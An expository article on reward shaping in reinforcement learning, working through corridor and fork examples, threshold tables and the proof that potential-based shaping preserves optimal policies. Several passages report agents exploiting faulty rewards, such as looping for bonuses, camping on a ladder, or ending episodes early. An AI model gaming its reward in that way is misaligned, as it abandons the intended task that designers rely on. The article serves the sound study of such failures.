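# Reward shaping that leads reinforcement-learning agents into dead ends

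## Rewards, shaping and dead ends

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring in as much reward as possible. After each action, the agent receives a reward, which is a number set by a rule that the task's designer writes. Reward shaping is the practice of adding further rewards to that rule so that the agent learns faster. A designer might add reward for partial progress or subtract a little for every step. These additions often help, but they can also make a move that leaves the task impossible to complete look like the best one available. An agent trained on them may then learn to make that move reliably.

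### A corridor with a side door

One small example illustrates most of the vocabulary. An agent starts in square 1 of a corridor of four squares, and the goal lies just beyond square 4. The agent can step forward from any square and step back from any square but the first. Square 2 also has a side door, which locks permanently behind the agent. On the other side, the floor slopes down to a pit. Whatever the agent does there, it falls in after some number of steps, which ends the episode (one attempt at the task). Reaching the goal also ends the episode and gives a reward of 1. Nothing else gives a reward.

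The agent's position is its state, and the moves open to it are its actions. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A Markov decision process consists of the states, the actions, the rule for where each action leads, the reward rule, the starting state and a discount factor. Most researchers in the field, including Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues (2020) in *PC-PG*, describe such tasks this way.

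The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward one step later counts. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode after this weighting:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight to the goal collects its reward of 1 on the fourth move, for a return of 0.9³ = 0.729. A slower route gives a smaller return, so discounting already favours speed.

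Two functions describe how good a position is. V(s) is the return an agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows a given policy. Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. Under the best policy, V is 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 in squares 1 to 4. In square 2, Q is 0.81 for stepping forward, about 0.66 for stepping back and 0 for the door. An agent with these Q values would only have to pick the action with the largest Q in each state.

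Both functions depend on the policy. If an agent picks at random among its available moves, for example, the value of square 1 is only about 0.14, because the agent often goes through the door.

A learning agent has to estimate the value of its actions from its own experience, so it must explore by trying actions whose value it does not yet know, as well as use what it has already found. Some methods explore little. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy in small steps, making an action more likely when it has led to higher returns than the alternatives. Agarwal and colleagues say the main drawback of these methods is that they are "local in nature". They improve on what the agent already does and can miss a much better policy that is very different. A policy is locally optimal if it is best by a limited test of this sort, such as comparing it with slightly changed policies, or considering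 only the next reward or a few steps ahead.

### Why designers add rewards

The agent receives a reward only when it reaches the goal at the end of the corridor. Until it first does so, its total reward in every episode is zero, so it has no basis for preferring one action to another.

In a corridor of four squares this hardly matters, because random wandering soon finds the goal. But if the corridor has twenty squares with a door in each, and the agent chooses between "forward" and "door" by tossing a coin, it reaches the goal with probability 1/2²⁰, about once in a million episodes. *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces* (Henaff, 2019) gives a chance of the same order for random exploration in a "combination lock", a test environment with 20 levels where half the actions at each level lead to a state from which the agent can't recover. *Kinematic State Abstraction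 and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a harder lock, with 100 levels and only one right action out of ten at each, which reduces the chance to 10⁻¹⁰⁰. In *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) call this combination of a distant reward and many ways to fail the "bridge effect", and observe that conventional exploration then often needs prohibitively many training steps.

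The task reward expresses what the designer wants done. The designer adds a shaping reward, F(s, a, s'), which may depend on the state, the action and the next state. The agent trains on the sum, called the shaped reward. Lee, Hong and Agrawal, in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, describe such additions as prior human knowledge about how to do a task. They consider the additions crucial to good performance in many applications, but warn that this knowledge may not be optimal and can limit what the agent learns.

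Two kinds of addition are common. A progress bonus is a positive reward for an intermediate achievement, such as placing one box on its target in a box-pushing puzzle. A step penalty is a fixed negative reward for every step, meant to encourage speed. Henaff uses a step penalty in a maze task where the agent gets 2.0 for reaching the goal, loses 0.5 for hitting a wall and loses 0.2 on any other step, with a limit of 100 steps. An agent that uses all 100 steps without reaching the goal loses at least about 20. Only reaching the goal ends the penalties early, so they encourage the agent to get there. The same step penalty would be riskier in the corridor with the pit, because falling in also ends the penalties.

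A designer can reward speed while keeping every success worth more than any failure. In *ABBEL* (2025), language models play a game of guessing a secret code, and a success after n of H permitted guesses earns (H + 1 − n)/H. The reward therefore falls from 1 for a success on the first guess to 1/H for a success on the last, while a failure earns −1.

### Dead ends, terminal failures and reward loops

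The space behind the side door is a dead end: a state from which the agent can no longer complete the task, whatever it does next. The definition follows Fatemi and colleagues, who describe an agent that reaches a dead-end state, goes on acting for a while, and arrives at an undesired terminal state regardless of the actions it chooses. (They also propose a way of exploring that steers clear of such states.)

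A terminal state ends the episode, in success or failure. In the corridor, the pit is the terminal failure and the sloping floor is the dead end. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) formally distinguishes the two. Its main example of a dead end is a patient in intensive care who is still alive but will die whatever treatments follow. It also gives a toy example, a grid with "life gates" and "death gates", in which an agent inside a dead end may take a random number of steps to reach the death gate, still choosing actions that cannot change the outcome.

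Dead ends are hard to learn about because of the delay between the mistake and its consequence. Going through the side door and stepping forward both bring a reward of zero, so the agent gets no sign of the mistake when it makes it. Suppose the designer sets a penalty of 1 for falling into the pit, and the fall comes ten moves after the door. With a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty shrinks to 0.9¹⁰, about 0.35, when the agent evaluates the decision to go through the door. The agent also has to work out which of the eleven moves caused the fall.

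A state can be unsafe without being a dead end. The medical paper calls a state a "rescue state" if some course of action from it is certain to reach a good outcome. All four squares of the corridor are rescue states. If the floor of square 3 gave way one time in ten, squares 1 to 3 would be neither rescue states nor dead ends, because the agent could still succeed from them but no policy would guarantee it. Some irreversible moves, such as walking into the goal, do not lead to dead ends.

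A reward loop is a different problem from a dead end, although discussions of faulty rewards often cover both. In a loop, the agent collects a bonus over and over without doing anything irreversible. Suppose the side door is removed and the agent receives 0.2 each time it steps forward into square 3. From square 2, walking to the goal gives a return of 0.2 + 0.81 = 1.01. Shuttling between squares 2 and 3 forever earns 0.2 on every second move, for a higher return of 0.2/(1 − 0.81), about 1.05. The goal remains two steps beyond square 3, and the agent can still go there at any time.

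The best-known shaping failures are loops, such as the simulated bicycle that rode in circles and the racing boat in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced several well-known shaping "bugs" to rewards that were not potential-based. Under potential-based shaping, as Wiewiora (2003) puts it, no cycle of states yields a net benefit from the shaping. Preventing loops does not necessarily prevent dead ends, though, because an agent needs to enter a dead end only once.

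### Antishaped rewards

A shaped reward is antishaped if, in the near term, it is higher for a move into a dead end than for the move that leads to the goal. Suppose a corridor leads to the goal and a side door leads to a dead end. A bonus for opening the door would make the reward antishaped, as would a step penalty that applied in the corridor but not behind the door.

The word "antishaped" is uncommon. Papers more often speak of deceptive or misleading rewards, terms that tend to be broader. *Superstition in the Network* (2019), which tests deep reinforcement learning on deliberately deceptive games, defines them as games whose reward structure leads away from an optimal policy, and does not mention dead ends. "Antishaped" was in use by November 2019. Henaff comes close to defining it when he describes problems in which the optimal actions temporarily bring lower reward than worse ones.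 That sense is also broader than the one used here, but the environment he applies the word to fits the narrow sense exactly, because it gives the agent a reward of 0.1 for entering a dead state and penalizes it for every step that avoids one.

Other researchers have built similar locks. The lock in *Hybrid RL* (2022) has only the bonus for the wrong move, and the one in *Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions* (2022) has only the penalty for the right move. *DARLING* (2026) uses a sink that keeps giving the agent a small reward for as long as it stays there. The researchers added these rewards to test which learning methods would be misled, not to help the agent.

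In the table, H is the length of an episode. The last two columns give the undiscounted total reward for an agent that enters the dead state immediately and for one that makes every correct move.

| Lock | Entering the dead state | Each correct step | End of the correct path | Total, dead state | Total, goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henaff | 0.1 | −1/H | 5 | 0.1 | about 4 |
| *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* | 0.1, half the time | 0 | 1 | 0.05 on average | 1 |
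| *Hybrid RL* | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| *Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions* | 0 | −1/H | 10 | 0 | about 9 |
| *DARLING* | 1/(8H), then the same every step | 0 | 1 at the better of two endpoints | about 0.125 | 1 |

In every row, the dead state is worth either nothing or at most one eighth as much as the goal. An agent that ends up in the dead state has therefore failed to maximise the reward it trained on.

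### A wrong optimum and a misled learner

An agent trained with a shaped reward may enter a dead end for either of two reasons, and each requires different evidence to establish and a different fix.

The dead end may be the true optimum of the shaped reward. Suppose the corridor has its side door again, square 3 has no bonus, and going through the door earns a reward of 0.9. In square 2, the door is now worth 0.9 and the walk to the goal 0.81, so a better learning method will only find the wrong optimum sooner. In a small environment, a designer can detect this fault in the reward by calculation, without training anything. Potential-based shaping prevents it under standard conditions because it leaves the best policies unchanged.

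The other possibility is that the goal is still the optimum and the learner settles on the dead end anyway. Cut the door bonus to 0.6. The walk to the goal, at 0.81, is again the best thing to do from square 2. But that figure assumes an agent that walks straight on afterwards, and an untrained agent does not. If it picks among its available moves at random, the values of the four squares satisfy

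V(1) = 0.9 V(2)

V(2) = (0.9 V(1) + 0.9 V(3) + 0.6) / 3

V(3) = 0.45 V(2) + 0.45 V(4)

V(4) = 0.5 + 0.45 V(3)

In the solution, V(3) is about 0.57, so stepping forward from square 2 is worth 0.9 × 0.57, or about 0.51, against 0.6 for the door. The agent could prefer the door even if its estimates were perfectly accurate, because they predict the return from its current behaviour. If it then takes the door more often, it gets less of the experience in squares 3 and 4 that would correct this preference. In a corridor this short, it would probably still reach the goal often enough to correct itself, but that seems much less likely over a hundred squares.

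A reward can mislead an agent even in an environment without dead ends. *Keeping Your Distance* (2019) studies a reward based on the agent's distance from its goal. Any state that maximises this reward also achieves the goal, but from an awkward starting position the policy gets stuck at a local optimum elsewhere. When the researchers marked that spot as an "anti-goal" for the agent to avoid, it quickly learned to reach the real goal. The same error is more serious when the wrong spot is a dead end, because the agent can no longer leave it within the episode.

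The two failures look the same on a training curve, because in both the agent goes through the door and the shaped return levels off. Telling them apart requires comparing the agent's shaped return with the highest return it could have collected under the same shaped reward.

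## When a shaped reward ranks a dead end first: the calculation

Whether a dead end is the true optimum of a shaped reward depends on the bonus, the step penalty, the distance to the goal, the discount factor and how long the episode continues after the agent enters the dead end.

### A fork and a corridor

An agent stands at a fork. One move takes it through a door into a dead end and pays a progress bonus, b. The other move is the first of n steps along a corridor. The last of those steps reaches the goal, which pays g and ends the episode. Every step costs c, including the step through the door. In the worked figures the corridor has 12 steps and the goal pays 10. The step penalty is 0.1 and the bonus 1, unless the text gives other values. (A common reward scheme for the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban makes the same three payments.)

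Suppose the episode stops as soon as the agent goes through the door, and leave discounting aside by setting γ to 1. The door is then worth b − c and the corridor g − nc, so the door is the better choice when

b + (n − 1)c > g

The left-hand side is the bonus plus the penalties the agent avoids by skipping the other n − 1 steps. With c = 0.1, the agent avoids 1.1 in penalties, so the bonus must exceed 8.9 for the door to be optimal. If the bonus stays at 1, the step penalty must exceed 9/11, or about 0.82. At c = 0.85, for example, the corridor is worth −0.2 and the door is worth 0.15.

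Which route is better depends on the length of the corridor as well as the payments. With b = 1 and c = 0.1, the goal is better in corridors of up to 90 steps, the two routes tie at 91, and the door is better from 92 steps on. A designer who tests a reward on small puzzles and then trains on large ones can therefore make the door the better route without changing the reward.

Now suppose that going through the door does not stop the episode. The agent wanders about behind it, still paying c for every step, until a time limit at step T. The door is worth b − Tc, and it is the better choice only when

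b > g + c(T − n)

With a limit of 100 steps, the bonus must exceed 18.8. The step penalty now makes the door less attractive instead of more. Both inequalities are cases of b > g + c(m − n), which gives the condition for the door to be better when an episode that goes through it lasts m steps in total. A step penalty favours whichever route ends sooner, and it has no effect on the choice when both routes take the same number of steps.

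Discounting lowers all these thresholds, because the bonus arrives at once and the goal's reward arrives on the twelfth step. The general condition is

b > γⁿ⁻¹g + c(γⁿ − γᵐ)/(1 − γ)

The table gives the amount the bonus must exceed for three lengths of the failed episode and three discount factors, with c = 0.1.

| Length of the episode through the door | γ = 1 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
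| 1 step | 8.9 | 7.9 | 2.5 |
| 12 steps | 10 | 9.0 | 3.1 |
| 100 steps | 18.8 | 14.2 | 3.4 |

At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the twelfth step is worth 3.1 at the fork, which accounts for most of the drop from 8.9 to 2.5. Discounting also makes a long stay behind the door less of a deterrent. Without discounting, continuing the episode to step 100 more than doubles the threshold. At γ = 0.9, the same 99 extra steps raise it by less than 1, because penalties a few dozen steps away are discounted to almost nothing. With a bonus of 1 and a door that ends the episode, taking the door becomes optimal once γ falls below about 0.84.

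### The prize inside a step penalty

A step penalty discourages slowness, but if it stops when the episode ends, it also gives the agent an incentive to end the episode, whether by succeeding or failing.

The proof takes two lines. In an episode of N steps, the penalties add up to

−c(1 + γ + γ² + … + γᴺ⁻¹) = −c(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ)

and the right-hand side is the same as

−c/(1 − γ) + γᴺ · c/(1 − γ)

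The term −c/(1 − γ) is the same for every policy, so it cannot change which policy is best. The other term is a single reward of c/(1 − γ) that the agent receives when the episode ends, discounted for the N steps it took to get there. If the episode never ends, γᴺ shrinks to zero and the agent never receives this reward. If N is random, averaging both sides gives the same result.

With c = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the prize is 10, equal to the reward for reaching the goal. An agent that has learned the way to the goal gets the prize on either route, and only the timing differs. At the fork, the prize is worth 9.9 if the episode ends after one step and about 8.9 if it ends after twelve. This difference of about 1 separates the top two entries in the middle column of the table.

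An agent that has not yet found the goal is in a worse position, because the only options it has experienced are failing now and wandering indefinitely. Wandering brings a total penalty of 10 in the long run, while failing at once brings a penalty of 0.1, even with no bonus on the door. Almost all of the prize counts towards failing. A penalty meant to hurry the agent to the goal therefore pushes it hardest towards a quick failure early in training, when it knows least.

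Subtracting a constant from every reward can reverse which policy is best if the agent can end the episode, though it has no effect if all episodes last equally long. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove a version of this for an idealised agent that knows its environment perfectly. The agent "dies" when it receives no further observations or rewards, and they show that it behaves as though death were a state that gives zero reward for ever. If its rewards are never negative, it avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death. If the same rewards are shifted down until all of them are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. They caution that practical agents may behave differently, but the argument needs little more than an agent that maximises its return and a termination worth zero, as in the fork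 with a terminal door.

The effect also occurs in software for imitation learning, in which an agent infers a reward from demonstrations. *DERAIL* (2020), a suite of small diagnostic tasks, reports that many of these programs wrongly give terminal states a value of zero. The agent then tends to end episodes early if the learned rewards elsewhere are negative, and to prolong them if the rewards are positive. On a task where ending early is correct, a bias towards stopping would look like skill. The suite tests for the bias with two versions of a task in which the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode. All rewards are +1 in one version and −1 in the other, so a program biased towards stopping does well on the −1 version and badly on the +1 version.

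Another case comes from simulated movement, where benchmarks often stop an episode when the agent strays too far from a desired region, such as by falling over, because stopping early speeds up training. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) reports a local optimum at which the agent ends the episode as early as it can to avoid further negative rewards, and criticizes earlier work for not stressing the danger enough. It suggests a penalty on termination, or an "alive bonus" for every step that does not end the episode. By the identity above, a bonus of a per step is equivalent to a penalty of a/(1 − γ) for ending the episode, which also applies when the agent reaches a terminal goal. The alive bonus therefore suits tasks such as staying upright, where success has no end point. In the fork, a large alive bonus would teach the agent to stay away from the goal.

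### A grid with a losing exit

So far the door has given a bonus, but failure can be the best choice even when it carries an explicit penalty, if the penalty for each step is harsh enough. A well-known example appears in the chapter *Making Complex Decisions* in the third edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. An agent starts in the bottom-left corner of a grid four squares wide and three high, with a wall in one square. The top-right square is an exit with a reward of +1, and the square just below it is an exit with a reward of −1. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. Every other square has the same reward, R, and there is no discounting.

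The best policy changes with R. When R is −0.04, the agent takes the long way round from the square below and to the left of the losing exit, to avoid slipping into it. Between −0.4278 and −0.0850, it takes the shortcut despite that risk. At −1.6284 or below, it heads for the nearest exit, even if that is the losing one. When R is positive, it avoids both exits forever, which is the alive-bonus problem again.

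The fork inequality roughly explains the harshest threshold. From the square beside the losing exit, the winning exit is one step further away. If moves never slipped, the agent would compare −1 with 1 − c and choose to lose when c exceeded 2. Slips make the extra step less reliable and increase its expected penalty, which lowers the threshold. Solving the equations for that square gives about 1.65, slightly above the textbook's 1.6284. The starting square is four moves from the losing exit and five from the winning one. *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021) shows the resulting policy, which sends the agent from the start along the edge of the grid and into the −1.

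How large would the penalty on failure have to be? Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, give a rule for tasks in which every state is a goal, an obstacle or neither, and in which goals and obstacles are final. If ordinary states carry a reward of −c, the rule is

reward for an obstacle < −c/(1 − γ) < reward for the goal

The middle term is the return from wandering for ever. It is also the termination prize with its sign reversed, so the rule requires the penalty for failure to be larger than the prize that comes with it. With c = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty for hitting an obstacle has to be more than 10. Zhou and colleagues prove that a reward of this kind always produces a policy that no other policy dominates. One policy dominates another if, at every point in time, it is at least as likely to have reached a goal and no more likely to have hit an obstacle, and at some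 point it does strictly better on at least one of the two.

They also tried rewards that only had to rank lava below an ordinary square and an ordinary square below the goal. Of 1,000 such rewards drawn at random for Russell and Norvig's grid, 90.5% led to a dominated policy. One of their examples gives −1 for lava, −0.9 for an ordinary square and 0 for the goal. With γ = 0.9, wandering forever has a discounted return of −9, while entering the lava has a return of −1. The result shows that ranking the outcomes correctly is a weak safeguard, but the percentage depends on how they drew the numbers and on this one grid, so it doesn't indicate how often designers make the mistake.

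To apply the rule, the designer needs to know which states are failures, but not how likely each move is to succeed. The designer may misclassify a dead end because it looks like progress.

### Locally optimal in three ways

In this version of the fork, the bonus is 1, the step penalty is 0.1, there is no discounting, and the door ends the episode. The corridor is worth 8.8 and the door 0.9, so the corridor is optimal by a wide margin, as intended. The reward is still antishaped, and the door is locally optimal by each of the limited tests a learner might apply.

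An agent that looks only at the next reward sees 0.9 for the door and −0.1 for the corridor.

Looking further ahead increases the door's lead over the corridor until the lookahead reaches the goal. Over k steps, with k below 12, the corridor returns −0.1k and the door still returns 0.9, so the door's lead grows from 1 with one step of lookahead to 2 with eleven. With twelve steps, the corridor's return includes the goal reward and rises to 8.8, against 0.9 for the door. The same pattern can occur without any bonus. With b = 0, the two moves tie on the next reward, but the door is ahead for any lookahead from two to eleven steps because going through it ends the step penalties. These calculations count only the rewards within the lookahead. Many agents also add an estimate of the value of the last state they look at. One step would be enough if that estimate were accurate, but early in training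 it is not.

The remaining test, the return under the agent's current policy, is the one that matters most for policy-gradient methods. Suppose that once the agent is in the corridor it takes the right action with probability p at each of the 11 remaining steps, and that a wrong action ends the episode without a bonus. The average return from choosing the corridor is

gpⁿ⁻¹ − c[1 + (1 − pⁿ⁻¹)/(1 − p)]

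where the square bracket is the average number of steps the agent takes. An agent that tosses a coin at every step gets about −0.3 from the corridor. At p = 0.8 it gets 0.3, still well below the door's 0.9. The corridor overtakes the door only when p reaches about 0.84, by which point the agent gets to the goal on roughly 15% of its attempts. In a corridor of 24 steps, p has to reach about 0.94.

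This is a demanding requirement, since the agent has to acquire most of the skill before its own returns favour practising it.

The result depends heavily on what a wrong step does. Suppose a mistake only wastes a step and leaves the agent where it was, with no time limit. The agent then loses 0.1 reward on the first step of the corridor and an average of 1.1/p on the rest, so the corridor ranks ahead of the door once p exceeds about 0.12. Dead ends along the right path do more than the bonus to make the door hard to unlearn.

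### The reward horizon

In *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, Laud and DeJong (2003) use the term "reward horizon" for how far ahead an agent must look. A task has a reward horizon of H if, from any state the best policy visits, solving the task for only H steps ahead is enough to find the right first action with a small chance of error. They also require that the returns not vary too much compared with the gap between the best plan and its rivals. The horizon can range from one, where a single reward settles each decision, to the length of the whole task.

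With a bonus of 1, an agent at the fork must look 12 steps ahead, the full length of the corridor, to find the right move. The horizon is therefore 12, the same as it would be without shaping. An agent that looks only a few steps ahead sees two equal options without shaping, but with the bonus the wrong one looks clearly better. In Laud and DeJong's account, the horizon measures how many decisions an agent makes before it gets *accurate* feedback. The bonus gives quick but inaccurate feedback, so it doesn't shorten the horizon.

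Laud and DeJong describe an algorithm whose learning time grows exponentially with the horizon, because it tries every plan of that length. The time grows only modestly with the number of states that a good policy visits, and does not depend on the total number of states. With two actions and no randomness, their bound on the number of plans to compare at a state is 2 for a horizon of one and 4,096 for a horizon of 12.

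The researchers tested the idea with a more ordinary learning method on a simulated two-legged walker, which took about 30 actions per episode. They used a shaping reward that had worked well before and varied how long the walker had to wait for it. With shaping after every action, the average distance walked first reached 11 metres after 1,400 episodes. It took 2,700 episodes when the walker received the average shaping reward only every 5 actions, 4,500 when it received it every 15 actions, and 7,000 with no shaping. Each figure comes from the average of ten runs. Learning was clearly slower with longer waits, but the results come from a single task and from shaping that the researchers had reason to think accurate.

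A short horizon makes a task easy to learn, even if it isn't the task the designer intended. Raising the bonus at the fork to 9, just over the threshold of 8.9, makes the door optimal under the shaped reward. The next reward is then enough to determine the optimal move, so the horizon falls from 12 to one. The agent will quickly learn to enter the dead end, and its training curve will look excellent. Helpful shaping must shorten the horizon without changing the optimum, and potential-based shaping can do both if its potential function is accurate.

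### When the agent can collect the bonus again

The thresholds at the fork are high because the agent receives the door's bonus only once. They are much lower if the bonus repeats. Suppose the agent receives b on every step behind the door until a limit of 100 steps, while still losing 0.1 per step. The door is the better choice when 100(b − 0.1) exceeds 8.8, so a bonus of 0.19 per step is enough, whereas a one-time bonus would have to exceed 18.8.

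*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies how small a misplaced reward can be and still ruin the result. Its example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, which gives no reward. Each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability, ε, and takes the agent to an instrumental goal (a state that matters only as a means), which gives a reward of −1. From there it can stay or move on to the terminal goal (what the human wants), which gives a large reward, M, and sends the agent back to the common state. A policy is measured by its average reward per step over an endless run.

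With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on averages about 0.19 per step. Suppose the designer or a reward model assigns the instrumental goal a reward of M/20 = 1 and leaves the other rewards unchanged. Staying there then earns 1 per step, while moving on earns only about 0.21, because each visit to the terminal goal is followed by a long wait in the common state. The best policy under the faulty reward is therefore to stay, but its true average is −1 per step, the worst possible. A reward of M/20 for the instrumental goal has this effect whenever ε is below 1/19.

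A progress bonus is open to the same mistake, since it rewards a state for what it is expected to lead to. Marklund and colleagues call this conflating reward with value, and define it as using as the reward a weighted mix of the true reward and the value function (up to scale and a constant). They prove that in their example any fixed share of value in the mix, however small, leads to the worst outcome once M is large enough and ε small enough. They also show that the mix can arise unintentionally. If people choose between short pieces of behaviour partly by what they expect to follow, a standard method of learning a reward from those choices can treat value as reward.

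Marklund and colleagues, in the version presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, name two properties that make an environment sensitive to such errors:

- Some states offer a high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
- Some states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but they pay well below the average reward.

Any task that ends at the goal has the first property in an extreme form, because the agent can collect the goal's reward only once per episode. Marklund and colleagues cite the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of a ladder on the way to a key. It could collect the learned reward there indefinitely, but finishing the level would have ended the game.

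Both examples are reward loops rather than dead ends, because the agent on the ladder could climb off it and the agent at the instrumental goal could move on at any step. The calculation also applies to a dead end that keeps giving reward. It is not yet known how far the result extends beyond the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues leave a general theorem to future work, and say that their definition of conflation is probably too strict to hold exactly in practice.

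### Conditions for the fork

The figures use g = 10, n = 12 and c = 0.1. There is no discounting except where γ appears.

| Comparison | The door is ahead when | Worked figure |
|---|---|---|
| Full return, door ends the episode | b + (n − 1)c > g | b > 8.9 |
| Full return, episode runs to step T | b > g + c(T − n) | b > 18.8 at T = 100 |
| Full return with discounting, door episode lasts m steps | b > γⁿ⁻¹g + c(γⁿ − γᵐ)/(1 − γ) | b > 2.5 at γ = 0.9, m = 1 |
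| Full return, door pays b on every step to T | T(b − c) > g − nc | b > 0.19 at T = 100 |
| Failing at once or wandering for ever | b > −γc/(1 − γ) | b > −9.9 at γ = 0.99 |
| Lookahead of k steps, k < n, door ends the episode | b + (k − 1)c > 0 | any positive b |
| Current policy, right with probability p per step, any error final | b > gpⁿ⁻¹ − c(1 − pⁿ⁻¹)/(1 − p) | p below about 0.84 at b = 1 |

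## Why potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged

In the examples so far, the agent keeps the bonus for going through the door whatever happens afterwards. Potential-based shaping makes it pay the bonus back. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is usually an estimate of how promising the state is. The shaping reward for a move from s to s' is the discounted change in potential:

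F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Ng and colleagues proved that adding a reward of this form leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, a property known as policy invariance. It holds for any task reward and any rule for where actions lead, and even for a badly chosen Φ, such as one that rates a dead end above the path to the goal. Φ must be bounded, and it must be zero at terminal states, as it is in all the examples below.

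### Adding up an episode

Suppose the agent makes three moves and passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. Its shaping rewards, each weighted by the discount factor, add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂))

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). They cancel, leaving γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). In an episode of N moves, all the intermediate potentials cancel in the same way, and the total is

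γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

This is a telescoping sum, which Grześ (2017) derives for finite episodes in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. Φ(s_N) is zero if the episode ends in a terminal state, and γᴺ shrinks to zero if the episode never ends, so only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent's choices don't affect where it starts, so shaping adds the same constant to the return of every episode from a given starting state.

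If one policy's expected return is 2 higher than another's before shaping, it is still 2 higher afterwards. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that this preserves the ranking of all policies, including which are best.

*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) draws a parallel between potential-based shaping and physics. The energy needed to carry a weight up a hill against gravity depends on the heights at the bottom and the top, not on the path between them. Similarly, the total reward that potential-based shaping adds depends on the start and end states, not on the path between them, with a correction for discounting.

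The cancellation doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its moves. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) uses this to extend the guarantee from policies that know the full state, as in the original theorem, to agents that see only a small area around them.

### The ranking of actions in each state

The telescoping sum compares whole episodes. A different proof shows what shaping does to a single decision. It starts from the Bellman equation, which relates the value of an action to the values of the actions available after it:

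Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s') + γ max Q(s', a')]

Here Q is the value under the best policy, R is the task reward, E is the average over the states the action may lead to, and the maximum is over the actions a' available in s'. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s') inside the brackets:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s', a') − Φ(s'))]

The first three terms inside the brackets are the shaped reward. If Q'(s, a) stands for Q(s, a) − Φ(s), the equation becomes

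Q'(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s') + F(s, a, s') + γ max Q'(s', a')]

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped task. When γ is below 1 it has only one bounded solution, so the action values under the shaped reward must be

Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Every action in state s loses the same amount, Φ(s). Their order stays the same, and so do the gaps between them.

Ng and colleagues note that the identity holds for any fixed policy, not only the best one. A policy whose return is 0.1 below the optimum is therefore still 0.1 below it after shaping.

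The identity also matters for a learner that compares actions by their return under its current policy. With an ordinary bonus of 1, the door had the higher return at the fork until the agent could take each corridor step correctly with a probability of about 0.84. If the only task reward is 10 for reaching the goal and all shaping is potential-based, the corridor has the higher return at every skill level above zero. But the difference can be very small. For an agent that takes each of the 11 remaining steps correctly half the time, it is about 0.005 without discounting, which would take a very large number of episodes to detect.

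Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two agents that use Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimated Q values and adjusts one entry after each move. One agent receives shaping rewards and starts with a table of zeros. The other receives no shaping but starts with Φ(s) in every entry for state s. Given the same experience, both make exactly the same adjustments. They also choose actions in the same way if their choices depend only on the differences between the Q values in a state, which is true of most common methods. For these agents, the potential acts as an initial guess, which experience then corrects.

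### Repaying a dead end's potential

Suppose the goal at the fork gives a task reward of 10, nothing else gives any, and γ is 0.9. The corridor then has a value of 10 × 0.9¹¹, or about 3.14, and the door has a value of 0. The designer mistakenly gives the space behind the door a potential of 5 and every other state 0.

Going through the door now earns 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. An ordinary bonus of that size would make the door the better choice. With potential-based shaping, the agent loses the 4.5 again in one of two ways:

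- **The episode ends.** When the agent falls into the pit, it moves from a potential of 5 to a potential of 0 and receives −5. If this happens on the move right after the door, the loss is worth −4.5 at the fork.
- **The episode runs on.** Each step behind the door earns 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5, or −(1 − γ)Φ in general. Over an endless stay these instalments are also worth −4.5 at the fork.

An episode that continues for a while and then ends combines the two. The table gives all amounts as valued at the fork.

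| After going through the door | On entry | Instalments | On termination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next move ends the episode | 4.50 | 0 | −4.50 | 0 |
| Ten steps inside, then the episode ends | 4.50 | −2.93 | −1.57 | 0 |
| The episode never ends | 4.50 | −4.50 | 0 | 0 |

In each case, the door is worth 0 and the corridor is worth 3.14, as they were without shaping. If going through the door itself ends the episode, the agent moves straight to a terminal state with a potential of 0 and never receives the 4.5.

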